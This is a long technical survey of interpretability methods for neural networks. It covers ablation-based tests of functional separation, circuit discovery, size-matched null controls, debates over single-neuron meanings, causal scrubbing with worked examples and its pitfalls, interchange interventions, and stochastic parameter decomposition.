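Any network that meets the unit-level condition also meets the other two, because reordering neurons is a special case of rotation (if reflections count as rotations) and rotation is a special case of an invertible linear map.

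The difference between a rotation and a general linear map matters when the signals' directions are not perpendicular. Suppose signal a lies along (1, 0) and signal b along (0.6, 0.8), so the activity is (a + 0.6b, 0.8b). Deleting the second coordinate leaves a + 0.6b, which still mixes the two signals. A general linear map can use the signals' directions as its axes, so it can delete b and leave exactly a.

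In the notation of Saha and colleagues, h is the network's activity at one layer and Q is the transformation. The new coordinates Qh divide into a block for job A, a block for job B, and a residual block for everything else. To ablate a job's block, they set it to zero and apply the inverse of Q to return to the original neurons. They score the results with a double dissociation index:

DDI = the smaller of the two intended losses − the larger of the two unintended losses, or 0 if this is negative.

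Suppose ablating A's block lowers accuracy by 80 points on job A and 10 on job B, and ablating B's block lowers it by 60 points on job B and 20 on job A. The index is then 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40.

Saha and colleagues applied this test to recurrent networks with 256 neurons, each trained on 11 tasks from neuroscience. They compared the Anti task, which requires pointing away from a stimulus, with the DM1 task, which requires choosing the stronger of two stimuli. One network used the softplus function, whose output is always positive, and another used tanh, whose output ranges from −1 to 1. By a standard measure of how much a neuron's activity varies in each task, 74% of the softplus neurons specialized in one of the two tasks, compared with 30% of the tanh neurons.

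| How the units were chosen | DDI, softplus network | DDI, tanh network |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons ranked by task activity | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Learned reordering of neurons | 0.59 to 0.73 | 0.08 |
| Rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

Rotation reveals a partial separation of functions for these tasks in the tanh network, which an experimenter who tested only neurons would have missed. Even with a linear map, the tanh network's index is well below the softplus network's, so the choice of neurons doesn't account for the whole difference.

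### Finding separation by fitting it

A rotation of 256 neurons has 32,640 adjustable numbers, and a general linear map has 65,536. With that much freedom, a fitting procedure might find directions that appear to separate almost any two tasks.

To guard against this, Saha and colleagues evaluate the ablations on data that they didn't use for fitting. They also limit the linear map's condition number, the ratio of its greatest stretch to its least. Separating the two slanted directions in the earlier example needs a condition number of 2, but separating directions only one degree apart needs about 115, because the map has to magnify tiny differences. Without a limit, nearly identical directions could count as separate units.

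The fitting procedure also optimizes something different from what the test measures. It trains a new readout for each task on that task's block, so that the block contains enough information for the task, while the ablation tests whether the network itself uses that information. In the softplus results, the fitted linear map scored lower than the rotation. Every rotation is a linear map, so the best linear map must score at least as high as the best rotation, which means the procedure doesn't simply maximize the index.

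Another control would be to split one task's trials randomly into two sets and try to separate them as if they were different tasks. A high index would mean that the method can create a dissociation where there is only one task.

The network also receives an input that identifies the current task. A subspace that carried only the instruction to do Anti would pass the ablation test, because deleting it would disrupt Anti and spare DM1, even if the same mechanism performed both tasks. The results therefore show that an experimenter can disrupt the tasks separately, but they don't establish that the network computes them separately.

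The ablation test removes one block at a time. An α sweep would add the isolation test by keeping A's block at full strength and multiplying the other two blocks by 1 − α. The residual block could make this difficult because Saha and colleagues found that it can hold information relevant to the tasks, apparently shared or redundant. A block might therefore fail in isolation because it has lost information that both jobs use.

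They also looked for separate subspaces in pretrained image and language models, but the evidence is of a different kind. In the image models, they fitted one subspace to content, such as the objects in a scene, and another to artistic style. They then found each test image's 99 nearest neighbours in each subspace. The style ratio is the number of neighbours with the same style in the style subspace divided by the number in the content subspace. The content ratio is the number of neighbours with the same content in the content subspace divided by the number in the style subspace. A ratio of 1 means no separation. The table gives the results for Swin-Base, an image transformer.

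| Transformation | Style ratio | Content ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering neurons | 1.10 | 1.02 |
| Rotation | 7.23 | 2.56 |
| Linear map | 16.08 | 5.26 |

Syntax and meaning showed a similar pattern in language models. The main exception was the ResNet family of image classifiers, where none of the transformations retrieved style well. In their abstract, Saha and colleagues describe the image and language results as dissociations under ablation, but the main evidence is this retrieval test, and they list behavioural tests as a next step. The ratios show that the model represents content and style in separable directions, but not that deleting the content directions would impair object recognition and spare judgments of texture.

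### Neurons selected by task

The tanh network might suggest that testing individual neurons is futile, but neuron-level tests have found clear separation in large language models. In the experiment on 46 tasks, where ablating a task's neurons did about ten times as much damage within its domain as outside it, Han and colleagues selected neurons by attribution patching. Each problem has a partner with a small change that reverses the answer, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. A neuron's score on the pair is

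(its activation on the partner − its activation on the original) × the gradient of the logit difference.

The gradient is how fast the difference between the two answers' logits changes with the neuron's activation. Multiplying it by the change in activation estimates the effect of replacing the activation, without a separate run for every neuron.

Before ablating any neurons, Han and colleagues measured how much the top 0.1% of neurons overlapped between tasks. The average overlap was 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. If these figures are intersections over unions, two random sets of this size would overlap by only about 0.05%, so even tasks in different domains share far more of their most important neurons than expected by chance. A clustering algorithm that grouped the tasks by overlap alone largely recovered the four domains, with an agreement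 score of 0.78 out of 1.

The overlap might only reflect vocabulary, since physics tasks mention objects and social tasks mention feelings. Han and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on GPT-2, which can represent such words but performed no better than chance on the reasoning tasks. GPT-2 showed a division between language and everything else, but not the divisions among formal, physical and social reasoning. This suggests that those finer divisions depend on being able to solve the problems. But GPT-2 differs from the newer models in many other ways, so it is an imperfect control.

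The main ablations replaced activations with values from the partner problem, so they were a form of spoofing and could have exaggerated the damage within a domain. Han and colleagues report similar results when they used means or zeros instead. The pattern also held when they selected anywhere from 0.05% to 5% of neurons.

### Whole components and single neurons

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compares large and small units in the same five language models, each with 2 to 4 billion parameters, on six tasks. For each of 1,000 examples per task, the researchers selected the 10% of units with the highest attribution scores. They did this once with whole attention heads and blocks of neurons as the units, and once with individual neurons. A task's circuit consisted of the units selected for at least half of its examples.

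They asked whether the circuits were consistent, meaning that different examples of a task use the same units. They measured this by reuse, the average fraction of an example's selected units that belong to the task's circuit. They also asked whether the circuits were specific to a task, using a specificity gap:

gap for task A = accuracy lost on A from ablating A's circuit − average accuracy lost on A from ablating the other tasks' circuits.

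Selectivity compares the damage that one ablation does to several tasks, so a fragile task can distort it. The specificity gap compares the damage that several ablations do to one task, so that task's fragility affects both sides of the comparison.

For circuits made of whole components, median reuse was 88.6%, but ablating another task's circuit did nearly as much damage as ablating the task's own (a specificity gap of only 0.7 percentage points). For circuits made of individual neurons, ablating the task's own circuit did far more damage than ablating another task's, but median reuse was only 3.9%, so in a typical case over 96% of the neurons selected for an example were not in the task's circuit.

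The component circuits overlapped because they contained many of the same blocks of neurons. Each block holds thousands of neurons, so ablating one can silence neurons that matter for many tasks. In a case study of a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, the few attention heads that all the tasks shared also had general-purpose roles.

The neuron-level result agrees with Han and colleagues' finding, but the low reuse of neurons across examples limits what either result shows about a task. The neurons in a task's circuit may be necessary for many of its problems without being most of the neurons the network uses on any one of them. Isolating only those neurons would silence nearly all the others that scored highly on each example.

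The choice of attribution method also affected the circuits. The figures above come from a method that averages the gradient over several points between the original and altered inputs. A different rule for passing importance back through the layers raised the component specificity gap to 5.4 points. The two methods' component circuits for the same task had an intersection over union of only 0.23, compared with 0.56 for the averaged-gradient circuits of two different tasks. A difference between two circuits is therefore weak evidence that their functions differ, especially if the circuits came from different methods.

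### Different circuits with the same function

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found different circuits when they kept the method and the task the same and varied only how common the tokens were in the model's training data. In the task, which tests copying, the model sees a sequence such as A B C D, later sees A B C again, and must predict D.

ACDC searches for a circuit by repeatedly removing the connections that affect the output least. Three runs for each of four token-frequency bands and a mixed control, on each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, produced 75 circuits. Circuits for rare tokens were systematically larger, and circuits from different bands contained different connections. A researcher who compared only the circuits' structure might have concluded that the models copy rare and common tokens in different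 ways.

Bayat Makou and colleagues then tested each circuit on every frequency band. The connections found for one band also helped on the others. In the four models above 70 million parameters, a core of connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal representations between bands also gave no sign that the model processed the bands differently. The researchers call this phantom specialization.

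Redundancy can explain why the search finds different circuits from different examples. When either of two connections is enough for the task, the search deletes whichever seems slightly less useful and then has to keep the other. A small change in the examples can reverse that choice. Repeated searches within the same band also gave different circuits, which supports this explanation.

The way a researcher isolates a circuit can make it look more accurate than it is. If the search keeps only one of an attention head's ten outgoing connections, a source-level test still restores all ten because the head belongs to the circuit, while an edge-level test restores only the selected one. Source-level testing has overstated circuit accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

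A control experiment showed that the circuit tests could detect real differences. The researchers trained small transformers to copy from the prompt when given one cue and to answer from memory when given another. In six of these models, direct ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different groups of components, and the circuit tests detected differences in both structure and function between the two circuits.

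Bayat Makou and colleagues acknowledge that they could have missed a very small specialization, because their transfer test could reliably detect only an accuracy advantage of at least 0.013 to 0.026, depending on the model. They didn't look for specialization at particular token positions or among features inside a component. A smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement showed the same pattern, but both tasks are narrow, and the result doesn't imply that circuits for unrelated tasks are interchangeable.

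The experiments on EMO's experts lacked a transfer test of this kind.

### Separating lost information from the size of the change

An ablation may do more damage in one part of a network than in another because that part is sensitive to any disturbance, rather than because of the information removed. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, tested this in image classifiers that combine attention blocks with Mamba blocks, which process an image's patches in sequence and carry forward a running summary.

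Replacing a block's output with its mean changes the signal by

Δ = mean output − actual output.

Their null experiment shuffles the entries of the change Δ and adds the result at the same place. If Δ is (3, −1, 0, 2), for example, the shuffled version might be (0, 2, 3, −1). Shuffling preserves the length of Δ, but the result no longer corresponds to what the block computed. The content effect is the damage from the real ablation minus the damage from the shuffled one. This null matches the size of the disturbance, whereas the size-matched null for groups of units matches the number and kind of units.

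On 50,000 images, the real and shuffled changes did almost the same damage to the smallest MambaVision model. The 90% confidence interval for the average content effect was −0.044 to +0.016 percentage points. In the same test, content effects reached 4.2 points in DeiT-Small and 1.0 point in Swin-T, two models that use only attention.

Part of the reason is that removing a MambaVision block does little harm. The average loss was 0.11 to 0.34 points across three model sizes, compared with 1.7 and 2.1 points in the other two models, so any damage due to a block's content was also small. Relative to total damage, the effect of content on accuracy was similar in MambaVision and Swin-T. Kousar and Zia therefore conclude that removing one block does little damage and that this damage depends mostly on the block's position, but not that the blocks compute nothing useful.

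Position matters especially here because the attention blocks always come after the Mamba blocks within each stage of the network. A change of the same size did several times more damage at the attention positions, so an experimenter who compared only the raw losses could mistake a difference in position for a difference in function.

Removing all the blocks of one type did 3.7 to 8.4 times as much damage as the total from removing each block alone. The damage from shuffled changes to the same blocks compounded much less, so the blocks seem to compensate for one another in a way that depends on what they compute. Removing one block at a time therefore missed most of what each type contributes in this network.

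The same control would work for an α sweep. At each value of α, the experimenter would shuffle the change in the layer's output caused by fading the other units, then plot the resulting loss as a second curve. If the two curves match, the experimenter can learn little from the loss about which information the silenced units supplied.

### Labels for single neurons

In the essay *Neural Networks are Already Clean*, published on 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that most neurons have one central meaning. According to extracts in the newsletter thezvi, Cammarata estimates from a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B that about 90% of "neuron poles" (apparently the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation) mainly do one thing, often with minor extensions of it. About 7% do two connected things, and 2–4% remain unexplained.

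Cammarata was arguing against the view that networks often store unrelated concepts in the same neurons because they have more concepts than neurons, an arrangement known as superposition. One of the best-known examples was a neuron in an image classifier that responded to both cats and cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape, which the pointed face of a cat shares with the front of a car seen at an angle. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, a revision of 30 October specifies that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is what they have in common.

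Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports a similar audit of GPT-2 XL. In 2023 Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of its 307,200 neurons, but he now thinks about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. The sampling error is about 4 percentage points either way, but what counts as one meaning is a larger source of uncertainty. thezvi also warns against treating the change from 1.7% to the 90% in Qwen as a like-for-like improvement.

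Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that Cammarata's definition of a neuron with a single meaning is too loose. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* quotes him as calling the work "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". Nanda also worries that researchers can't guarantee a complete account of what a neuron does. For example, a neuron for pointed objects might contribute to something different when another neuron is also active.

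Cammarata's percentages come from labelling what makes neurons active, and activity is the weakest evidence of function. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* argues that a short description or a coherent set of inputs isn't enough to show that a unit has a single meaning. The unit must also correspond to one variable with a causal role in the network's computation, and splitting it further must not improve the explanation.

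A neuron with one clear label can also contribute to several tasks. The V-shape neuron might help the network recognize both cats and cars, so ablating it would damage both. Cammarata's claim is therefore compatible with finding that content and style share neurons in image models. Mixed responses don't prove superposition. The post *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* points out that mixed responses also occur when a network's features are perpendicular to one another but not aligned with its neurons, as in the example with signals a and b.

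Ablating a neuron could test whether its label describes what the network uses it for. If the network uses the neuron to detect V shapes, silencing it should also affect how the network classifies other pointed objects, such as the corner of a pool table. If only the classification of cats and cars gets worse, later layers use the neuron more narrowly than its label suggests. The experimenter could also replace only the neuron's weak activations with their mean and keep the strong ones. If this made the network worse at classifying inputs unrelated to the label, the neuron would have a role that the label leaves out.

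Isolating a group of neurons with related labels would show whether they can do a job together. The experimenter would keep a group because one neuron out of 307,200 would probably achieve almost nothing alone. They would silence the layer's other neurons, then compare the result with those from keeping random groups of the same size and from silencing the whole layer. Testing the group on other jobs would then show whether it was specialized.

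Testing Nanda's concern about combinations requires measuring interactions. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion pairs of neurons, too many to ablate one by one. An experimenter could use the labels to choose pairs that should be unrelated, then check whether silencing both neurons does more or less damage than expected from silencing each one separately.

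## Causal scrubbing as a test of a claimed function

Suppose a network receives three random digits, z₁, z₂ and z₃, and must answer "yes" if z₁ or z₂ is greater than 3. Unit A outputs 1 when z₁ > 3, unit B outputs 1 when z₂ > 3, and a later unit, D, answers "yes" if it receives a 1 from either. If we isolate A by setting B to zero, the network is right 76% of the time, and isolating B gives the same score. Each unit can evidently do part of the task alone, but the scores don't show which digit each unit reads or what it computes from that digit.

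Ablations are better at showing which parts of a network matter than what information each part processes, as Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues note in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, Redwood Research's full account of causal scrubbing from 2022. Causal scrubbing tests claims about what information a part processes. If the only information A provides is whether z₁ > 3, replacing its output for z₁ = 5 with its output for z₁ = 8 should make no difference.

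### From a claim to a set of swaps

The experimenter first writes the claim as a hypothesis with three parts:

- The network's graph, G, breaks its calculation into steps, called nodes, with arrows showing which results each step uses. The experimenter may redraw G, for example by splitting a sum into its terms, as long as its output stays the same on every input in the dataset.
- The interpretation graph, I, is a simpler calculation with steps that people can understand, such as "z₁ > 3".
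- The mapping, c, links each node of I to the node of G that supposedly does the same job. It doesn't specify how the network encodes the result.

Any node of G without a counterpart in I is unimportant under the hypothesis. The scrub then works backwards from the network's output:

1. Draw a reference input at random and record its correct answer.
2. For each important node that feeds the current one, draw a new input that gives the same value as the reference at the matching node of I.
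3. For all the unimportant nodes that feed the current one, draw a single input completely at random, and use their outputs on it.
4. Make each input from step 2 the new reference for its own node, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until every path reaches the network's input.
5. Calculate the network's output from the swapped parts and score it against the correct answer from step 1.
6. Repeat with many reference inputs and average the scores.

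A single run can therefore combine pieces of many different inputs. Chan and colleagues prove that the scrub randomizes the inputs as much as possible while preserving the joint distribution of the values arriving at each node of I.

They report the result as the share of performance recovered:

share recovered = (scrubbed score − shuffled score) / (intact score − shuffled score).

The shuffled score comes from comparing the network's outputs with the correct answers to other, randomly chosen inputs. The share can exceed 100% or fall below zero.

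### One scrub, worked through

The three-digit network is adapted from an example by Chan and colleagues. Suppose it also has a unit C, which feeds D but doesn't affect its answer. The hypothesis is that A corresponds to "z₁ > 3", B to "z₂ > 3" and D to "either is true", and that C is unimportant. Let the reference input be (5, 6, 7), for which the correct answer is "yes".

| Node | What the new input must match | Input drawn |
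|---|---|---|
| D | "Either is true" gives yes, as for (5, 6, 7) | (8, 0, 4) |
| A | "z₁ > 3" is true, as for (8, 0, 4) | (4, 1, 9) |
| B | "z₂ > 3" is false, as for (8, 0, 4) | (2, 3, 6) |
| C | Nothing | (1, 9, 0) |

A should depend only on z₁, so it keeps the 4 and takes its other two digits from another random input, giving (4, 2, 5), for example. B keeps the 3 and might receive (0, 3, 8). A then outputs 1, B outputs 0 and D outputs "yes", which matches the reference. Both digits were above 3 in the reference and only one is in the scrubbed run, but under the hypothesis this difference should not change D's output.

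With the right hypothesis, every scrubbed run gives the correct answer. Suppose instead that the experimenter swaps the units' roles, claiming that A checks z₂ and B checks z₁. The scrub then gives A a z₂ that matches the reference but a random z₁, the digit A uses. Likewise, B gets a matching z₁ but a random z₂, the digit B uses. Accuracy falls to 73%, the same as with shuffled answers, so the share recovered is 0%. A smaller mistake lowers accuracy less. If the claim for A is "z₁ > 5", scrubbed accuracy is 89% and the share recovered is about 60%.

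The experimenter can also scrub a unit while it is isolated. With B set to zero, swapping A's output between inputs that agree on whether z₁ > 3 leaves accuracy at 76%. Swapping it between inputs that agree on whether z₂ > 3 lowers accuracy to 57%. Running this scrub at α = 1 would test whether a claimed feature accounts for the isolated unit's performance.

### Balanced parentheses

Chan and colleagues tried the method on a small transformer with three layers of two attention heads each. The transformer judges whether a string of up to 40 parentheses is balanced, like "(())", and it was right on 99.99% of the random strings in the experiment. Their earlier, unpublished work had suggested that the network makes two checks. The count check tests whether the string has as many opening as closing parentheses. The horizon check tests whether, reading from right to left, the opening parentheses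 never outnumber the closing ones. The string "())(" passes the count check but fails the horizon check because its last character is an opening parenthesis.

Their initial hypothesis was that one head in the second layer and one in the third do the count check, while the third layer's other head does the horizon check. They then revised this hypothesis and added detail.

| Hypothesis | Loss | Share recovered | Accuracy |
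|---|---|---|---|
| Intact network | 0.0003 | 100% | 100% |
| Two heads check the count, one checks the horizon | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
| Count heads also check that the string opens with "(" | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| As above, specifying what the count heads read | 0.55 | 88% | 87% |
| Instead specifying what the horizon head reads at each position | 0.97 | 77% | 85% |
| The same, with a more accurate account of what it reads | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
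| Detailed accounts of both kinds of head | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |
| Shuffled answers | 4.30 | 0% | 61% |

Adding the check on the opening character improved the score, but it was hard to tell from the initial 88% that anything was missing. Strings that pass the simple count check usually pass the corrected version too, so swaps based on the wrong feature usually did little to lower the score. Chan and colleagues warn that scrubbing doesn't clearly penalize a claimed feature that is highly correlated with the true one.

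The percentages also overstate how well the hypotheses do. About 26% of the strings are balanced, and a program that ignored the string and always gave a 26% probability of "balanced" would have a loss of about 0.57. By the formula, that is 87% recovered. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the scrubbed network, which stays confident and so has a high loss on each mistake. But its accuracy is also modest. It is right 82% of the time under the most detailed hypothesis, compared with 74% for always answering "unbalanced". Chan and colleagues say that the share recovered isn't very meaningful as a fraction and is mainly useful for comparing hypotheses.

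One of their controls makes such a comparison. In their account, the count heads depend on information from a particular head in the first layer. When they replaced that head's output with its output on a random string, the share recovered fell only from 88% to 84%. Most of the 88% therefore doesn't depend on this part of the account being right.

### Induction in a small language model

The second experiment used a language model with two layers of eight attention heads each and no blocks of neurons. Two heads in its second layer appeared to be induction heads, which predict that a repeated word will be followed by whatever followed it before.

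Chan and colleagues tested the model at words where induction tends to help. Replacing the two heads' outputs with their outputs on other text raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213, so the heads mattered. The percentages in this experiment are shares of that 0.053 increase. They can't be compared with the results of the parentheses experiment, which used a different baseline.

The hypotheses concern an attention head's queries, keys and values. The match between the current word's query and an earlier word's key determines how much the head attends to that earlier word, and the values carry the information the head passes on. In the standard account of induction, the queries and values come directly from the words, while the keys come from a first-layer head that copies each word's predecessor.

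| Hypothesis | Queries | Keys | Values | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Every first-layer head contributes, through its average attention | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Queries and keys also use the last three words | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Some first-layer heads' actual attention matters | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Most of those heads act as if attending only to the current word | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
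| Predecessor head behaves differently around some punctuation and short words | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The standard account recovered only 35% when all three parts were scrubbed together. A unit can therefore do roughly the job it is labeled as doing even when the standard account of how it does so leaves out most of what matters.

The 91% hypothesis scores highest but explains less than the two lower-scoring ones, because it leaves several first-layer heads unscrubbed and so doesn't specify what they compute. Chan and colleagues accepted a lower score to test a more specific account, then regained some of the difference by describing when the predecessor head behaves unusually. Because they used the scores to guide these revisions, testing the final version on fresh text would be fairer.

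### Separate functions as a hypothesis

Causal scrubbing can also test whether several units have separate functions. The procedure here is derived from the algorithm. The experimenter names the feature that each unit supposedly computes, then runs two scrubs for each reference input:

- In the joint scrub, all the units' outputs come from one new input that agrees with the reference on every named feature.
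- In the independent scrub, each unit's output comes from its own new input, which has to agree with the reference only on that unit's feature.

The rest of the network runs on the reference input. If the named features are all that the network uses from these units, both scrubs should preserve performance. If only the joint scrub preserves it, the units depend on one another in a way the features don't capture. If both scrubs lower performance, the features are probably wrong or incomplete.

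Suppose two networks each have to add two numbers, a and b. In both, one unit outputs a plus an error, the other outputs b plus an error, and the network adds the two outputs. Each error has mean zero and variance 1, and doesn't depend on a or b. The two errors are unrelated in the first network, while in the second they are always equal and opposite, so they cancel. The table gives the expected squared error.

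| Network | Each unit alone, on its own number | Intact | Joint scrub | Independent scrub |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated errors | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Opposite errors | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The units look the same in both networks when each is tested alone. The independent scrub shows that the second pair is coordinated, because its error rises from 0 to 2 even though each unit still supplies its own number as accurately as before. The joint scrub shows that the named features don't cause this rise. Isolation can't reveal this kind of coordination because it measures each unit without its partner.

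The parentheses experiment was partly a test of this kind, since it drew a separate string for each of the three heads. The network kept 91% accuracy under the best version of the hypothesis, which suggests that the count and horizon heads work largely independently. The separation is not complete, because on strings that failed only the horizon check, the count head in the last layer still signalled "unbalanced" about half the time, although the other head was supposed to detect that failure.

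Independent draws can also make a nearly correct hypothesis look bad. The horizon head detects a failure at any position, and the position-by-position hypothesis allowed a separate string to be drawn for each of up to 40 positions. If each draw had a 2% chance of carrying a stray sign of failure, 40 draws would produce at least one 55% of the time. Something like this seems to have happened, because the scrubbed network was strongly biased towards "unbalanced" under that hypothesis.

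Separate draws can also raise the score for a bad reason. Chan and colleagues made the same hypothesis more specific by drawing several components of the signal at each position from different strings. The share recovered rose from 77% to 84%, although a more specific claim should be harder to satisfy. They concluded that the improvement wasn't legitimate, because mixing the strings had diluted the stray signs of failure. A hypothesis that permits separate draws also permits joint ones, so it should pass the test with both.

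A vague claim can pass trivially. The three digits have 1,000 possible combinations. If A's feature is "z₁ > 3", any of 600 inputs can replace one that starts with a 5. If the claim is only that A uses all three digits in some way, the scrub can replace each input only with itself, and the network recovers 100%. Experimenters should report how many swaps a hypothesis allows. Chan and colleagues had no settled way to reward specific hypotheses, but they suggested limiting how much a hypothesis can reduce the randomness of the swaps.

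Numerical features raise a similar difficulty, because few inputs may share exactly the same value. The parentheses experiment solved this by predicting a head's output from the proportion of opening parentheses, then splitting the real output into the prediction and a remainder. The remainder could come from any string. The loss barely changed, from 0.55 to 0.53, which supports the claim that the head encodes the proportion in the predicted way.

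### How wrong hypotheses pass

Scheurer, Phil3 and colleagues (2023), in *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, tested the method on small calculations whose workings they knew. The method did well on a calculation that added four digits in a fixed order. They scrubbed this calculation under all 24 possible claims about the order. The correct claim had a loss of zero, as did the one that only swapped the first two digits, which makes no difference to the result. The other claims had higher losses, which rose with the number of steps they had wrong.

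Causal scrubbing failed to reject a false hypothesis about a calculation that already made mistakes. The calculation added several digits and a final number that was either −1 or +1, then wrongly added 2 to the total. The hypothesis was that the final number didn't matter. The average error was 2 both before and after scrubbing, so the share recovered was 100%. When the final number was −1, scrubbing raised the average error to 3, because half the time the replacement was +1 and the total was 4 too high. When the final number was +1, scrubbing lowered the average error to 1, which cancelled the increase.

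The same failure can occur with the three-digit network. Suppose A really outputs 1 only when z₁ > 5, so the network is right 92% of the time. Scrubbing it under the claim that A checks "z₁ > 3" again gives 92% accuracy, so the false claim passes perfectly. However, the intact network always fails when z₁ is 4 or 5 and z₂ is 3 or less, while the scrubbed network fails on about a tenth of all inputs where the answer is "yes", whatever their digits.

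Comparing the loss on each input before and after scrubbing would reveal both false claims. Scheurer and colleagues recommend this, and report that researchers at Redwood told them they were starting to do it. Chan and colleagues preferred the average because matching a network on every input requires explaining its random noise as well. An untrained network with random weights would need an elaborate explanation, even though it does nothing interesting. An average is enough to explain why a network does well overall, but a claim about what one unit computes should hold on individual inputs.

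A hypothesis can also predict every output correctly while misdescribing how it is computed. Scheurer and colleagues tested a calculation that outputs "true" if 1/x₀ is smaller than 1/x₁. The hypothesis was that it checks whether x₀ > x₁. The two checks always agree for the digits 1 to 9, so the scrubbed loss was zero. They can disagree outside that range. For example, if x₀ = −1 and x₁ = 2, the calculation outputs "true" although x₀ is smaller.

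One of the method's authors replied under the post that a more detailed hypothesis can often distinguish such cases. If the interpretation graph breaks a sorting algorithm into its steps, the scrub should fail when the network sorts differently. Scheurer and colleagues agree that greater detail helps. In the same reply, the method's author also proposed using causal scrubbing to derive a strong prediction from a hypothesis. The hypothesis then loses support if the prediction fails, but isn't proven if it succeeds.

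Chan and colleagues describe a more extreme case, in which the hypothesis supplies knowledge that the network lacks. A model has to guess one binary digit of a scrambled number. Half the questions are easy, and a right answer scores 2 points and a wrong one −1. The other half are hard, and a right answer scores 10 points and a wrong one −20. "Don't know" always scores zero. A model that can't unscramble the number should guess on easy questions and say "don't know" on hard ones, which averages 0.25 points per question.

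The false hypothesis is that the model's output represents its guess on easy questions and the correct answer on hard ones. To scrub a hard question whose answer is 1, the experimenter draws any input for which the hypothesis gives 1. Half the time this is another hard question, on which the model outputs "don't know". Otherwise it is an easy question on which the model guessed 1. The scrubbed model therefore seems to answer half the hard questions correctly and none wrongly, and its average score rises to about 2.6 points.

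A score that far above the intact model's would make most experimenters suspicious. Smaller gains are more likely to mislead them because they can offset something the hypothesis leaves out. If an induction head adds 10 to a logit, an opposing head subtracts 3 and other parts add 3, a hypothesis that includes only the induction head appears complete because the other contributions cancel. Chan and colleagues consider most of their examples too contrived to arise in honest research. They propose letting an adversary add details to a hypothesis to see whether its score changes.

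Even without such tricks, the share recovered is a single number that is hard to interpret without a reference, as the essay *interpretability science* argues. A size-matched null could provide one. The experimenter would sort the inputs into random groups of the same sizes as those the claimed feature creates, scrub under many such groupings, and check how far the real claim's score exceeds theirs.

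### Swaps that should change the answer

Causal scrubbing makes swaps that should have no effect, whereas an interchange intervention can make a swap that should change the answer in a predictable way. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) defines an interchange intervention as running a network on a base input while fixing some of its parts at the values they would have on other inputs, called source inputs. The experimenter makes the same swap in a simpler model of the calculation and checks whether the two outputs agree. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps on which they agree.

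One example in the original three-digit network uses (5, 1, 7) as the base and (2, 6, 7) as the source. The base answer is "yes" because z₁ > 3. If the experimenter replaces A's output with its output on the source, the interpretation graph predicts "no", because neither comparison is then true. Causal scrubbing would never make this swap, because the two inputs differ on the feature that A supposedly computes.

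This test also detects the false claim that passed on average. If A actually checks "z₁ > 5", the network's answer after swapping A's output between random pairs of inputs matches the false claim's prediction only 92% of the time, and the correct claim's prediction 100% of the time. The network's mistakes can't hide the difference, because the test compares the network's output with the interpretation's output, not with the correct answer.

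Geiger and colleagues place both methods within causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal model faithfully summarizes a more detailed one. They treat causal scrubbing as a form of ablation. Their theory also covers functions that share neurons, because the experimenter can make the swap in rotated or otherwise transformed coordinates. Experimenters can score the match by the average discrepancy or by the largest one. Some earlier work uses the largest, which avoids the cancellation problem.

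Geiger and colleagues also use "separable" in a weaker sense than having separate functions. They count individual activations, perpendicular directions and attention heads as separable components because an experimenter can intervene on each one independently. Eight heads that all do the same job would qualify. Units must be separable in this sense before an experimenter can test whether they have separate functions.

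Both methods require the experimenter to propose a function before testing it. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* calls this a clear limitation of interchange interventions, since an experimenter who tests the wrong hypotheses can miss structure in the network. A low score is therefore evidence against the proposed function, but the unit may still have another function that nobody has thought to test.

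## Partial and adversarial ablation of weight components

Parameter decomposition, unlike causal scrubbing, doesn't require the experimenter to propose a function or name a unit in advance. Researchers train a set of components that add up to the network's weights, aiming for only a few to matter for any one input. They find out which ones matter by ablating the others, completely or partly, in many combinations.

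### Importance and random masks

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey present one version of this method in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025). They write each weight matrix W as a sum of C simple matrices:

W ≈ U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + U_CV_Cᵀ.

Each component adds a direction U to the layer's output, scaled by how much of a direction V the layer's input contains. Both directions can involve many neurons, and there can be more components than the matrix has rows or columns. The method can therefore separate functions that share neurons, though a single function may require grouping several components.

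For each input, every component has a causal importance g between 0 and 1, which indicates how far it resists ablation. The experimenter draws a number r between 0 and 1 for each component and multiplies the component by

mask = g + (1 − g) × r.

A component with g = 1 always stays at full strength. One with g = 0 can have any strength from 0 to 1, and one with g = 0.4 can have any strength from 0.4 to 1. The importances are right if the network's output stays about the same for every combination of strengths within these ranges.

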